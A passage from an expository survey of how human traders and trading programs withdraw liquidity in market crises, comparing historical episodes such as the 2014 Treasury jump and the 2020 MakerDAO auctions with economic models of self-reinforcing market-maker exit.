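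NYSE's own figures suggest that the trading floor improves prices, though the exchange has an interest in that conclusion. NYSE reported that on the first day of reopening its opening prices were 5 per cent closer to the trading that followed than in the previous week, while Nasdaq's were 1 per cent further away, but one day is very little evidence. The designated market makers worked remotely again from 28 December 2020 to 22 January 2021, and NYSE's *DMMs Return to the Floor (and to Auctions)* (2021) reports that auctions after trading halts produced better prices once they were back. But the exchange measured each auction's error as a percentage of the share's price range that day. Volatility rose in the week the market makers returned, and wider ranges make that percentage smaller even if the auctions are no better.

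Cox and Woods (2021), in *COVID-19 and market structure dynamics*, found that programs also traded significantly less that spring, both in the weeks of high uncertainty and while the floor was closed, although the programs that remained appeared to improve market quality. *Stock liquidity and algorithmic market making during the COVID-19 crisis* (2023) reports that algorithmic traders did not withdraw disproportionately, and that liquidity fell least in the shares where they were most active, though those shares might have stayed more liquid anyway. The comparison with Nasdaq controls for any withdrawal by programs across the whole market. But if the floor closure led programs to leave New York shares in particular, some of the widening in spreads was due to their withdrawal and only indirectly to the absence of people.

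This comparison is useful because a health rule removed the floor traders, who would have left whatever prices did. In most crises, the conditions that drive people out also widen spreads, so it is hard to tell how much their leaving widened them further. Because the rule forced the traders out, the study measures the effect of their absence but can't show whether one frightened trader's exit leads to the next. The exchange announced the closure five days ahead, and share prices rebounded in the weeks after it. Trading was somewhat worse without the floor, but it did not break down.

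### Oil traders in the pit and on the screen

Comparing who leaves a market voluntarily requires people and programs trading in it under the same rules. *Liquidity Provision Under Stress* (Raman, Robe and Yadav, 2016) uses confidential records from such a market, US crude oil futures, covering January 2006 to June 2009. Until 5 September 2006, all daytime trading took place face to face in the pits of the New York Mercantile Exchange. The market makers there, known as Locals, never had a duty to quote prices, and neither did the programs that arrived when electronic trading began.

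The researchers compared three groups. Fast programs made more than 2,000 trades a day and held almost nothing overnight. Locals traded in the pits. "E-Locals" were individual exchange members who traded on the electronic system fewer than 450 times a day, a limit based on what the busiest pit traders could manage. The E-Locals could include some slow programs, but it is very unlikely that any person was counted as a fast program.

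They then looked at hours when price volatility was more than two standard deviations above normal. The fast programs' share of trading fell by about a third of a standard deviation in those hours, or very roughly from 29 to 23 per cent of volume. They also posted a smaller share of the waiting orders that others traded against. Locals in the pits did not measurably pull back, either before or after the programs arrived, and e-Locals became slightly more active. Total volume was a little higher, so the programs' trading fell by less than their share did. The programs retreated only partially, and these hours were much calmer than the afternoon of 6 May 2010.

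When customer orders were one-sided, with many more customers wanting to buy than to sell or the reverse, the fast programs' share of trading fell only about a third as much as it did in volatile hours. Locals in the pits, who had not pulled back when prices were volatile, supplied less liquidity when orders were one-sided. Slower and faster intermediaries in the E-mini differed in much the same way during one-sided selling in 2010.

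Raman and colleagues think the difference comes from information. A fast program's advantage is that it reacts quickly to other people's orders, but it has no special knowledge of oil. High volatility often means news is arriving, and then the program risks trading with people who know more. Lopsided orders reflect less news, so they are less risky for a program that can resell quickly.

A shortage of oil storage in Oklahoma gave them a way to test this. Buyers who hold the futures contract until it expires collect their oil in Cushing, a small town with large storage tanks. In the winter of 2008–09 the tanks were close to full, and the price of oil there moved less closely with prices elsewhere. People with local knowledge could judge how much space was left, while public figures came out only once a week. Fast programs pulled back two to four times as much then as in the months after the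 investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and much more than human traders did. The programs that kept trading also widened their spreads more than the e-Locals did.

The researchers rejected the explanation that people were steadier because they could see whom they were dealing with, since e-Locals traded anonymously and behaved like the Locals in the pits. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because more than half of the pit traders also traded on the screen and may have carried over what they heard in the pits. A later version of the research, summarised in CAFRAL's *Liquidity Providers In Extreme Periods* (2024), an abstract from an Indian research centre, reaches the same conclusion and attributes the difference to automation. That seems to conflict with the idea that New York's floor traders were useful because they met in person, but the New York study measured the quality of prices,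 while this research measured traders' willingness to keep dealing.

The people who stayed were also taking part in a smaller share of trading. E-Locals took part in about 25 per cent of electronic trading in the winter of 2006–07 and about 13 per cent in 2008–09, while the fast programs' share roughly doubled to 58 per cent. Almost all futures trading in the pits had ended by then. Competition in ordinary times had driven out many of the traders most willing to deal when prices were volatile.

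Human traders can't always choose freely, either. In March 2026, during the war in the Middle East, volatile prices triggered trading firms' internal limits on the size of their traders' positions. Traders said this reduced liquidity and reinforced the volatility in at least four energy markets, according to Argus Media's *Volatility limits liquidity in energy paper markets* (2026). A trader under such a limit has to cut back much as a program would, even if confident about the price.

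### The end of the Swiss franc cap

For more than three years the Swiss National Bank had kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs. On the morning of 15 January 2015 it abandoned that policy without warning. The euro dropped to around 0.85 francs within minutes and then recovered to roughly one franc.

Breedon, Chen, Ranaldo and colleagues (2018), in *Judgement Day*, studied currency trading records that distinguish programs' orders from people's. They found that programs withdrew liquidity from franc trading and added price swings that carried no information, while human traders did the opposite. They found no evidence that the programs spread the damage to other currencies.

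This is the clearest case of people staying while programs left, and it fits the explanation from the oil market. The announcement changed what the franc was worth, and years of prices held above 1.20 gave a program little guidance on the new value. A currency dealer could read the announcement and make a rough guess. Still, the people who stayed were too few or too cautious to stop the price from falling almost 30 per cent before it recovered.

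### Twelve minutes in US government bonds

On 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year US Treasury bond fell by 0.16 percentage points between 9:33 and 9:39 a.m., with no news to explain the move, and had nearly recovered by 9:45. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so the price jumped by a little over 1 per cent, and sellers were scarce. *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a joint report by staff from the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC, reconstructs the morning.

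The comparison groups firms by type of business. Principal trading firms trade with their own money, almost entirely by program. Bank-dealers also use programs but do more by hand, especially when trading bonds rather than futures. The comparison is therefore between firms with more automation and firms with less, which only approximates a comparison between programs and people.

The trading firms and bank-dealers protected themselves in different ways. The trading firms kept their spreads tight but offered much smaller quantities, which accounted for most of the fall in market depth, to about 20 per cent of its usual level. They made most of this cut before the price jump, in the hour after weak retail sales figures came out at 8:30. The bank-dealers widened their spreads and for short periods made few or no offers to sell bonds. Some firms switched off their automatic quoting and traded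 by hand or by telephone.

Neither group stopped trading. Volume during the jump was six to ten times its average. In ten-year bonds, the trading firms' share of volume rose to about 74 per cent, while the bank-dealers' share fell to 21 per cent, then recovered to about 34 per cent as the price came back down. The price moved in small steps throughout, without the sudden gaps people might expect in such a thin market.

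Some of the trading firms' programs sold to buyers as the price rose, as a market maker would, while others bought aggressively and pushed the price further up. The staff checked whether the aggressive purchases came from market makers offsetting what they had just sold, and found that most of them added to positions the firms already held. A count of the programs that stayed would therefore include some that steadied the price and others that made the move worse.

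How this case compares with the oil study depends on how withdrawal is measured. Raman and colleagues used shares of completed trades. By that measure, the most automated firms in the Treasury market became more active during the jump, even though they offered far smaller quantities than usual. The oil programs could likewise have cut the size of their waiting orders by more than their share of trades suggests. Still, the cases show a consistent pattern. In oil and the franc, where news changed what the asset was worth, programs pulled back more than people. In Treasuries during the jump and the E-mini in 2010, there was little fresh news about value, and the fastest firms kept trading while others pulled back.

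No exchange or official stopped the jump in bond prices. Traders in Treasury futures, like those in the E-mini, could see only the ten nearest price levels. Around 9:39, the price had risen far enough to bring several large, older sell orders into view, and it began to fall at about the same time. Most of those orders never traded. The staff did not claim that the appearance of these orders caused the reversal. If it did, the price recovered because traders could see that there were willing sellers.

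### Auctions that closed at zero

Cryptocurrency markets leave more of the emergency response to programs. In MakerDAO, a lending system on the Ethereum network, borrowers deposit a cryptocurrency, mostly ether at the time, and receive Dai, a token meant to be worth one dollar. If the deposit loses too much value, the system's software auctions it to recover the debt. The bidders, known as keepers, usually run bots.

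On 12 March 2020 the price of ether fell by more than 40 per cent and the software started almost 4,000 auctions, according to *Optimal Bidding Strategy for Maker Auctions* (2020). Ethereum users pay a fee for each transaction, and fees rise when the network is busy. Many keepers could not get their bids through. The few who did could win with bids of zero. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (2026) reports that they took about $8 million of ether almost free.

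People noticed the problem while it was happening. *Episode 77* of the project's meeting notes summarises a call that day in which a participant described one keeper who was paying about three times the going network fee and bidding close to zero, with no rival bids. Somebody asked whether zero was a valid bid, and it was. An auction closed ten minutes after the last bid, but creating new tokens to cover the losses had a two-day delay. Humans exited here through lack of time, because they understood the problem within hours but could do nothing about the auctions already running.

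Researchers disagree somewhat about why the other bidders disappeared. High fees are the usual explanation, but *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021) blames faulty bots that failed when the price fell so far. *StableSims* (2022) adds that keepers needed Dai to bid and had to leave it locked up while an auction ran, so some may have run out of money. Each of these problems would have affected many keepers at once, since they used the same network and needed the same token.

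Dai itself became scarce. Borrowers who wanted to escape an auction had to buy Dai to repay their loans, which pushed its price above a dollar and made repayment more expensive for everyone else. *While Stability Lasts* (2020) describes this as a deleveraging spiral. People had to intervene to end the crisis. The project sold new tokens to investors to cover the shortfall in its accounts, and it began to accept USDC, a token backed by dollars, as collateral. It later redesigned the auctions to prevent them from settling far from the market price and to let keepers borrow the money for a bid.

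### The liquidations of 10 October 2025

On 10 October 2025 the US government announced large new tariffs on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices collapsed. Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of borrowed positions within 24 hours, the most ever in a single day, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). Bitcoin fell to 18 per cent below its record high, and many smaller tokens fell much further.

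Most of these positions were in perpetual futures, contracts with no end date that traders can buy with a small deposit. Someone who puts down $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position loses the whole deposit if the price falls by 10 per cent. The exchange's software sells the position shortly before that point without waiting for the trader to act, and the sale can push the price down towards the level at which the next trader's position is sold.

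Such a sale needs a buyer, and buyers were disappearing. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) tracks the effective number of liquidity providers per token, which gives larger providers more weight. Ten equal providers count as ten, while a market dominated by one provider counts as little more than one. The average fell from 8.7 at 18:00 UTC to 5.2 at 20:00 and 2.8 at 21:00, when the largest provider supplied about half of the liquidity in a typical token. It was back to 6.9 by midnight. These readings are an hour or more apart, too far to tell whether the providers left before the worst selling or because of it.

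If nobody will take a failing position at a price that covers the loss, an exchange can force traders on the winning side to close their positions against the losers. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes this practice, called auto-deleveraging, as a response to severe disruption. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that such closures on Hyperliquid, a large exchange for perpetual futures, came to about $2.05 billion that day, many of them between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC.

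The participants did not choose this exit, and it gives them a new reason to sell. A trader who owned tokens and had bet on a fall to protect their value would lose that protection in the middle of a crash but still hold the tokens. Five minutes left a person hardly any time to replace the bet, though a program might have managed it.

It is unknown how many of the liquidity providers that left were people. Account records on some exchanges show who supplied liquidity, but not whether a human decided to stop. Binance no longer makes detailed records of individual liquidations public, so outside researchers can't follow the forced sales there closely. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) compares this collapse with six earlier ones on Binance, but had to infer the state of borrowing from indirect measures. The October crash is good evidence that liquidity providers can leave and return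 within hours, but we can learn little from it about human decisions.

The table sets these episodes side by side.

| Episode | Who left or cut back | Who stayed | What prices did | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYSE floor, March–June 2020 | All floor brokers; designated market makers lost their manual role | Programs, and market makers working remotely | Spreads and pricing errors rose compared with Nasdaq; the market as a whole recovered | The floor reopened in stages |
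| Oil futures, 2006–09 | Fast programs, most of all during the Cushing storage shortage | Human traders, in the pits and on screen | Volatile; Cushing oil partly separated from other oil prices | Volatility eased; storage became less tight |
| Swiss franc, 15 January 2015 | Programs | Human traders | The euro fell from 1.20 francs to about 0.85, then returned to about 1 | Traders settled on a new price without the cap |
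| US Treasuries, 15 October 2014 | Trading firms cut order sizes; bank-dealers briefly stopped offering bonds | Both groups kept trading | The ten-year yield fell 0.16 points and nearly recovered within 12 minutes | Unclear; large sell orders came into view at the turn |
| MakerDAO, 12 March 2020 | Most bidding bots | A few keepers bidding near zero | Ether fell more than 40 per cent; some collateral sold for almost nothing | The project sold new tokens and accepted dollar-backed collateral |
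| Crypto futures, 10 October 2025 | Many liquidity providers; traders whose positions the exchanges closed | Fewer than three effective providers in most tokens | Bitcoin fell to 18 per cent below its peak; many smaller tokens fell further | Unclear; most providers were back within about three hours |

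## Mathematical models of withdrawal that feeds on itself

Records of these episodes rarely show whether one departure prompted the next. Mathematical models cannot determine this either, but they can show what market conditions would be needed for departures to spread.

Economists call decisions strategic complements when one participant's decision makes the same decision more attractive to others. Exits from a market are strategic complements if each one makes staying less profitable for the remaining traders. Often the opposite is true, as when a shop gains customers because its rival has closed. Most of the models below are used to find the conditions under which exits begin to hurt the remaining traders instead of helping them. The equations apply equally to people and programs, so "exit" in this section means the departure of either kind of trader.

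### Why leaving normally limits itself

In Grossman and Miller's *Liquidity and Market Structure* (1988), market makers profit by bearing risk until a final buyer arrives. If some leave, the rest can charge more, and the higher profit attracts replacements. In the long run, the number of market makers adjusts until the supply of immediate trading meets demand.

Replacement traders arrive too slowly to help in a crash that lasts 13 minutes. Until they arrive, the market can bear only as much risk as the traders already there can take on.

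*Liquidity and Market Crashes* (Huang and Wang, 2008) explains why sellers might outnumber buyers. In its model, every trader who wants to sell has a counterpart who wants to buy the same amount. If taking part were free, they would all trade, their orders would match, and the price would not move. But traders other than market makers have to pay to take part, and this payment represents the cost of gathering information, working out a strategy and raising money.

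More sellers than buyers then decide that taking part is worth the cost. Traders whose circumstances have just changed expect further risks and won't always be in the market to trade them away, so they all want to hold fewer shares than they otherwise would. Suppose two traders hold 100 shares each, and without this concern one would sell 50 and the other would buy 50. If the concern makes each want 20 fewer shares, the seller now wants to sell 70 and the buyer wants to buy only 30. In the simplest version of the model, a trader's gain grows with the square of the number of shares they want to trade, so the seller gains more than five times as much as the buyer. If the cost of taking part lies between those two gains, only the seller takes part.

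After a small shock, nobody enters the market to trade. When a shock exceeds a certain size, many sellers enter at once and the price drops abruptly, even without news about the company. Sudden rises are less likely than sudden drops, and the price recovers later. This pattern roughly matches real crashes.

In this model, a crowd of sellers makes it more worthwhile for buyers to enter, which partly corrects the imbalance, so exits are not contagious. Buyers are missing because taking part is expensive, and they would all be there if it cost nothing. Automation removes only some of that cost. A trading firm can keep a program in the market all day at little extra cost, but a pension fund's managers still need time to decide on a purchase.

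Lowering the cost of supplying liquidity during a crisis may not help either. Huang and Wang's *Market Liquidity, Asset Prices and Welfare* (2008) shows that making liquidity cheaper to supply on the spot can leave people worse off overall, whereas coordinating who takes part can leave them better off.

### Selling because others may sell

Depositors' fear of being last in the queue can cause a run on a bank even when its loans are sound. Bernardo and Welch (2002), in *Financial Market Runs*, apply this idea to shares. In their model, no investor needs cash today, but each may have to sell tomorrow. Market makers dislike risk and pay less for each additional share. An investor therefore sells today if today's average price is higher than the expected value of waiting, which includes the chance of having to sell tomorrow to market makers who already hold many shares.

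Suppose a share is worth 100, and market makers would pay 100 for the first share and 80 for the last, with the price falling evenly in between. If everybody sells today, they get 90 on average. Someone who waits gets 80 if forced to sell tomorrow and otherwise has a share worth 100. Selling today is better if the chance of a forced sale exceeds one half.

Below one half, some investors sell and the rest wait. If a shock tomorrow would hit everyone together, the shares sold today rise quickly with the danger:

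| Chance of having to sell tomorrow | Shares sold today |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 50% or more | 100% |

In this example, people sell because they fear what may happen tomorrow, and each extra seller makes selling today slightly less attractive by lowering the price. For selling to be contagious, market makers must cut their bids by increasing amounts as their inventories grow. Early sales then lower tomorrow's price more than today's, which gives others a reason to sell immediately.

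A strict queue would end the run. Investors who knew they were last in line would do better to wait, then so would those just ahead of them, and so on up the line. Bernardo and Welch point out that an auction after a trading halt removes the queue, because every order gets the same price. The E-mini nonetheless recovered right after such an auction on 6 May 2010. Runs can also end when investors who learn that they won't have to sell start buying alongside the market makers.

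Fear becomes self-fulfilling more easily when falling prices force people to sell. *Liquidity Black Holes* (Morris and Shin, 2004) models short-term traders with private loss limits and long-term investors who buy what the traders sell, but only at lower and lower prices.

When traders are forced to sell at set price limits, one exit triggers another only if it lowers the price to the next trader's limit. Suppose each exit lowers the price by 1, and four traders have limits at 95, 94, 93 and 92. A fall to 95 forces out the first trader, whose sale takes the price to the second trader's limit, and so on until all four have left and the price is 91. If the limits were 95, 92, 89 and 86, the same fall would force out only the first trader, and the price would stop at 94.

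Morris and Shin's traders also anticipate each other's sales. A trader near the limit knows that others may sell first and push the price past it, so selling early makes sense. Because limits are private, nobody knows exactly when the others will sell. Morris and Shin nevertheless calculate a single trigger point at which the rush begins. The price then falls sharply and recovers in a V shape. Wider gaps between limits would weaken the loop. More long-term money would also weaken it, because each sale would then move the price less. The firms whose systems paused on 6 May had limits of this general kind.

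Traders who borrow face limits that their lenders can tighten. Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen modelled this in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (2009). Suppose a dealer has $10 million of its own and a lender requires a 10 per cent margin, meaning the dealer must fund a tenth of its holdings itself. The dealer can hold $100 million of bonds. If their price falls by 5 per cent, the bonds are worth $95 million and the dealer has only $5 million of its own money left. That supports $50 million of bonds, so it has to sell $45 million worth. If the price swings also alarm the lender and it doubles the margin to 20 per cent, the dealer can keep only $25 million of bonds and has to sell $70 million worth.

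Those sales lower the price for the next dealer. Economists call the feedback from losses a loss spiral and the feedback from lenders' demands a margin spiral. A dealer may have to sell even if it thinks the bonds are a bargain. The loop can start only if dealers are already close to their borrowing limits and lenders are unsure whether a falling price reflects bad news or a shortage of buyers. Dealers with spare capital, or lenders who hold margins steady, would break it. In an extension of Bernardo and Welch's model, a lower price similarly raises the chance of a forced sale, which adds to the fear of one.

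### Traders who cannot see the orders

A liquidity shortage can also spread through the traders who need liquidity, even when those who supply it are not frightened. Normally, people trade less when trading becomes expensive, which eases the shortage. *High frequency trading and fragility* (Cespa and Vives, 2017) shows how this response can fail when some dealers are present only part of the time and some traders cannot see what has just happened.

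The model has two rounds of trading. In the first, a group of traders sells shares to reduce its risk, and two kinds of dealer buy them. In the second, those traders buy the shares back, but only the "full" dealers, which resemble high-frequency traders, remain. The other dealers have left the market with some of the shares, so the returning traders push the price up. A second group of traders arrives and tries to profit by betting against this predictable rise.

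If these newcomers can see exactly how much the first group sold, their bets offset the rise and calm the market, but if they know only roughly, their bets add noise. The first group then expects a less certain price in the second round, so it sells more in the first round to get rid of risk, even though selling has become more expensive. The same uncertainty makes full dealers bet less on the recovery. Both reactions make the first round less liquid, which leaves more shares with the part-time dealers and gives the newcomers a bigger imbalance to bet on.

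The same market can then settle at three different levels of liquidity, but only if the asset's payoff is very uncertain, there are few full dealers, and first-round traders are very averse to risk. The newcomers' information must also be good enough for them to bet on but too poor to make their bets reliable.

In one numerical example, a technical fault disconnects 6 per cent of the full dealers. The market drops from its most liquid state to its least liquid, so a given sale moves the price 16 times as much. If everyone can see the earlier orders, the same fault increases the sale's effect on the price by about 3 per cent. Cespa and Vives chose these numbers to show what is possible and did not estimate them from a real market. The effect can also jump when the market has only one possible state. In an example of this kind, losing 10 per cent of the full dealers roughly triples the effect,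 compared with an 8 per cent increase when orders are visible.

Better information breaks this loop, but a small improvement can make matters worse at first. Newcomers whose information is slightly better but still unreliable trade more aggressively, which adds to the uncertainty. Adding full dealers can also reduce liquidity in an opaque market, partly because the second-round price becomes less predictable.

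In a later revision, *Market opacity and fragility* (Cespa and Vives, 2023), the first group trades in both rounds and the feedback loop runs between the two groups. When newcomers can see the earlier orders, they take the other side of some of them, which reduces the load on the dealers. When they can't, a rise in their trading costs makes prices riskier for the first group, which trades less. This frees some of the dealers' capacity, and the newcomers use it to trade more despite the higher cost. Making orders more visible and adding always-present dealers both raise total welfare when the market has a single stable outcome. But in an opaque market, extra dealers can create several possible outcomes instead of one.

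These models describe the third kind of human exit, in which people cannot keep up. The newcomers have money and are willing to trade, and would have supplied liquidity if they had known what was happening. US Treasury prices turned in October 2014 when large waiting sell orders became visible, which is at least consistent with this idea.

### Herds, riders and market makers

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) gives the most direct account of market makers driving each other out. It models a liquidity pool with market makers working alongside it.

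Trading takes place in rounds. Herd-followers buy if the price rose in the last round and sell if it fell, whether or not this makes money. Riders trade in the same direction to profit from the herd, then close their position one round later. They resemble the high-frequency traders in the E-mini. Market makers take the other side of the herd's orders, earn a spread, and also close their position after one round. News also moves the price, up or down with equal probability.

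| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| h | Herd mass: units the herd-followers trade per round | 0.3 |
| X | Rider capital: the most units riders can open per round | Varies |
| w | Units riders actually open; equal to X when all take part | Varies |
| σ | Share of the herd's orders that market makers absorb | 1 if all are present |
| φ | Spread a market maker earns per unit absorbed | 0.2 |
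| κ | Fee a rider pays to open and close one unit | 0.12 |
| λ | Price change caused by one unit of net buying | 1 |
| s | Typical size of price moves caused by news | 1 |
| z | Riders' units minus absorbed herd units, w − σh | Varies |
| a | Chance that the next move keeps the same direction when the last two moves agreed | 0.618 |
| b | The same chance when the last move was a reversal | Depends on z |
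| q | The same chance averaged over all rounds | Depends on z |

A trend is established after two moves in the same direction. Riders closing old positions then cancel out riders opening new ones, and market makers' trades cancel out in the same way, so only the herd pushes the price. The trend continues unless news outweighs that push. The chance that it continues is a = G(λh/s) = G(0.3), or about 0.618, where G(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve is below x.

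After a reversal, riders trade in the same direction both to close their old positions and to open new ones, so they push twice as hard. Market makers also push back twice as hard. The total push is h + 2z, and b = G(λ(h + 2z)/s).

Every reversal is followed by one round to which b applies, so these rounds make up a share 1 − q of all rounds. Therefore q = (1 − q)b + qa, which gives q = b/(1 − a + b). The value of q rises with the number of riders and falls with the number of market makers.

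### Why market makers leave together

When the herd is buying, a market maker sells to it and plans to buy back in the next round. All orders in a round trade at the average price for that round. The herd raises the price by λh in the first round, and half of that rise is above the market maker's selling price. In the next round the herd pushes the price up again with probability q and down with probability 1 − q, which changes it by λh(2q − 1) on average. The market maker's buying price includes half of that change. The two halves add up to λhq, the market maker's average loss on the price. The effects of the riders' and market makers' own trades cancel out between opening and closing.

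A market maker therefore earns φ − λhq per unit. When some market makers leave, the group absorbs less of the herd's buying, so new trends last longer and q rises. Those who stay then lose more on the price while earning the same spread, which makes leaving a strategic complement. The numbers below assume rider capital of 0.4.

| Herd orders absorbed | q | Loss on the price | Profit per unit after the spread | Average downward run, in rounds |
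|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.644 | 0.193 | +0.007 | 2.81 |
| Half | 0.673 | 0.202 | −0.002 | 3.06 |
| None | 0.693 | 0.208 | −0.008 | 3.26 |

Market makers are profitable if they all stay, but if more than about 37 per cent leave, the rest lose money and leave too. A downward run is a series of rounds in which the price falls every time. It begins with a reversal, then continues into the next round with probability b and into each later one with probability a, so its average length is 1 + b/(1 − a).

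Market makers can also leave without anyone going first if rider capital is high enough. They break even when λhq = φ, which in the example requires q = 2/3, b = 0.764 and z = 0.21. When market makers absorb the whole herd, z = X − 0.3, so they break even at rider capital X = 0.51. They then all leave, and the average downward run jumps from 3.00 to 3.37 rounds.

If rider capital now falls back to 0.50, the market makers do not return. With nobody absorbing orders, z equals X, and a market maker that came back alone would lose money until rider capital fell below 0.21. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that participants who left at one level of stress return only at a much lower one. The gap of 0.3 between leaving and returning equals the amount of herd trading that the market makers used to absorb, so the more a market relied on them, the further rider capital must fall from the level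 at which they left before they return.

| Rider capital | Average run while capital is rising | Average run while capital is falling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.20, market makers present | 2.20, market makers present |
| 0.30 | 2.62, market makers present | 3.14, market makers absent |
| 0.50 | 2.98, market makers present | 3.36, market makers absent |
| 0.60 | 3.44, market makers absent | 3.44, market makers absent |

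In Aldridge's simulation, where riders and market makers adjusted gradually to what paid best, the market makers left at about 0.6 and came back at about 0.1. The gap was wider than in theory because they adjusted slowly near the two thresholds.

The rise from 3.00 to 3.37 is only 12 per cent, even though all the market makers have left. Market makers can shorten a trend only at its start, because in an established trend their new positions cancel out the old ones they are closing. The average downward run in this example can't exceed 3.62 rounds, however many riders there are. The example is better evidence for a sudden exit and a slow return than for a catastrophic fall in price.

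Each additional rider also makes trends last longer and riding more profitable, which attracts more riders. Aldridge also simulated a market without market makers, with a fee of 0.2 and rider capital of 1, in which learning agents could ride, trade against the herd or stay out. When 15 per cent of the agents began as riders, almost all eventually stayed out, but when 40 per cent began as riders, 98 per cent ended up riding. In the second case, the average downward run lasted 3.59 rounds, compared with 2.62 for the herd alone. The initial share of riders can therefore determine whether a market fills up with the traders who drive market makers out.

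### Why a fee fails and a payment works

Someone who trades against the herd without earning a spread gets −λhq − κ, which is a loss even if the fee is zero, and a higher fee makes it bigger. A uniform fee can drive riders away, and in the version without market makers, a fee above about 0.216 would remove them all. But the herd would keep trading with nobody trading against it, and the average downward run would stay at 2.62 rounds. With market makers and no riders, it would be 2.00.

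Paying market makers works because the money goes to the traders who absorb the herd's orders. Exchanges already do a version of this through maker-taker pricing, which charges traders who take a waiting offer and pays a rebate to those who posted it. In the example, a rebate of 0.01 would raise market makers' earnings from 0.20 to 0.21. They would then stay until rider capital reached about 0.77 instead of 0.51, and return once it fell to about 0.47 instead of 0.21. The charge to takers also helps if it is high enough to make riding unprofitable.

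Aldridge's rebate goes to market makers whichever way the herd is trading, so an exchange would not need to predict the market. It would need to distinguish trades that absorb the herd's orders from trades that follow the herd, and in the Treasury market in October 2014, the trading firms' programs made both kinds.

### What volatility and turnover miss

A regulator might hope to spot a dangerous market before the market makers leave. Aldridge shows that some of the usual measures can't do it, using a simpler version of the model with no riders or market makers. In one market everybody follows the last price move, and in another of the same size everybody trades against it. The return in each round is

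r = βD + news,

where D is +1 if the last move was up and −1 if it was down. The feedback β is λ times the herd's mass minus λ times the mass of those trading against it, so it is positive in the herding market and negative in the stabilising one.

Over a long period, D is +1 and −1 equally often, so returns are an equal mixture of "news plus β" and "news minus β". Changing the sign of β swaps the two halves, so both markets have the same volatility, share of bad rounds and turnover. Similarly, a price that goes up, up, up, down, down, down has the same number of rises and falls as one that goes up, down, up, down, up, down, but in a different order.

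The order strongly affects how long a fall lasts. When the feedback is as strong as the news, the average downward run lasts 6.3 rounds in the herding market and 1.2 in the stabilising one.

Serial statistics, which compare each return with the one before, can distinguish herding from stabilising trade. The simplest counts how often the price moves the same way twice running. When feedback is as strong as the news, this happens 84 per cent of the time under herding and 16 per cent under stabilising trade, and about 27 returns are enough to tell them apart with at most a 5 per cent chance of error. If the feedback is a tenth as strong, the count could need up to about 2,700 returns, and any test would need at least about 80. Regulators could also compare volatility over one round with volatility over two, since moves build on each other in a herding market and partly cancel out in a stabilising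 one. Grossman and Miller's earlier model also links serial patterns to liquidity, with a lower correlation between successive returns in a more liquid market.

The signal is harder to interpret in real prices. This comparison showed no clear feedback in either direction in hourly data on three cryptocurrencies, taken from a companion study in which Aldridge and colleagues trained trading agents. Bad hours still clustered because calm and turbulent periods each tend to persist, which Aldridge's model leaves out. A regulator would have to account for changes in volatility before looking for herding. A crash lasting minutes might also end before there were enough independent observations.

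### How much depends on the assumptions

The model's most important assumption is that the spread is fixed. In most markets, dealers widen their spreads when they find trading riskier, as the bank-dealers did in Treasuries in 2014. In Grossman and Miller's account this restrains withdrawal, but the model rules it out. In the example with rider capital of 0.4, the last market maker would break even if the spread rose from 0.200 to 0.208. A spread of 0.218, only 9 per cent wider than the original, would keep market makers in the market however many riders there were. The collapse is therefore most plausible where an exchange, a contract or slow-moving software stops the spread from adjusting.

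The market makers are also identical, so they all leave at the same moment. With rider capital of 0.4, if their costs were distributed evenly over a range slightly wider than a tenth of the spread, they would leave gradually, with no gap between leaving and returning. Real firms may well differ by that much, but firms that use the same data, limits or software would be more alike than their costs suggest.

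In the model, every rider and market maker closes its position after one round. This assumption reasonably describes a fast program with a tight inventory limit, but not a dealer who can wait for a price to recover. Waiting would not be profitable in this model anyway, because the price has no underlying value to return to. Aldridge notes that arbitrage with an outside price could counteract the herd, which nothing in the model does. The model therefore suits a token that trades mainly in one pool better than a share that trades on a dozen exchanges, unless the links between those exchanges fail, as Menkveld and Yueshen think they did in 2010.

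The pool also loses no deposits. If its depositors withdrew, each trade would move the price further, λ would rise, and market makers would lose more on every unit. The depositors' withdrawal could then lead market makers to exit too.

The model does not distinguish a human market maker from a program. Both leave when they expect to lose money, and neither leaves because the price feed might be wrong or an exchange might cancel its trades. The model can't represent a supervisor who switches off a profitable program, or one who keeps an unprofitable program running out of duty. Its learning agents choose among a few fixed ways of trading, while an AI agent with access to news could do much more. Aldridge's central prediction can still be tested. It is that market makers should leave abruptly as trend-following money grows, and return only after that money has shrunk well below the level at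 which they left. Testing this would require account records that separate market makers from trend followers.

### Structural features that let exits spread

The models point to the following features, some of which create the initial shortage of buyers while others turn one exit into the next.

| Feature of the market | Model | What would weaken its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Market makers can bear only limited risk, and replacements take time to arrive | Grossman and Miller | Faster entry by new market makers |
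| Being present is costly, so more sellers than buyers turn up | Huang and Wang | Cheaper constant presence, or coordinated participation |
| Investors fear a forced sale later and don't know their place in the queue | Bernardo and Welch | Strict order of execution; new buyers |
| Traders have loss limits close together | Morris and Shin | Limits further apart; more long-term money |
| Dealers borrow heavily, and lenders raise margins when prices swing | Brunnermeier and Pedersen | Spare capital; steady margins |
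| Some dealers are present only part of the time, and some traders can't see earlier orders | Cespa and Vives | Clear and timely information about orders |
| Many riders follow a herd, and market makers earn a spread that doesn't rise with their risk | Aldridge | A payment to market makers; a charge that deters riders; a spread that can widen |

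## Markets too fast for people: price records and laboratory experiments

The traders in these models have time to compare staying with leaving. But share prices can plunge and recover in less than a second, too fast for a person to make that comparison. People who would have bought at the low price miss the chance because they are too slow, not because they are afraid.

### Price moves that last less than a second

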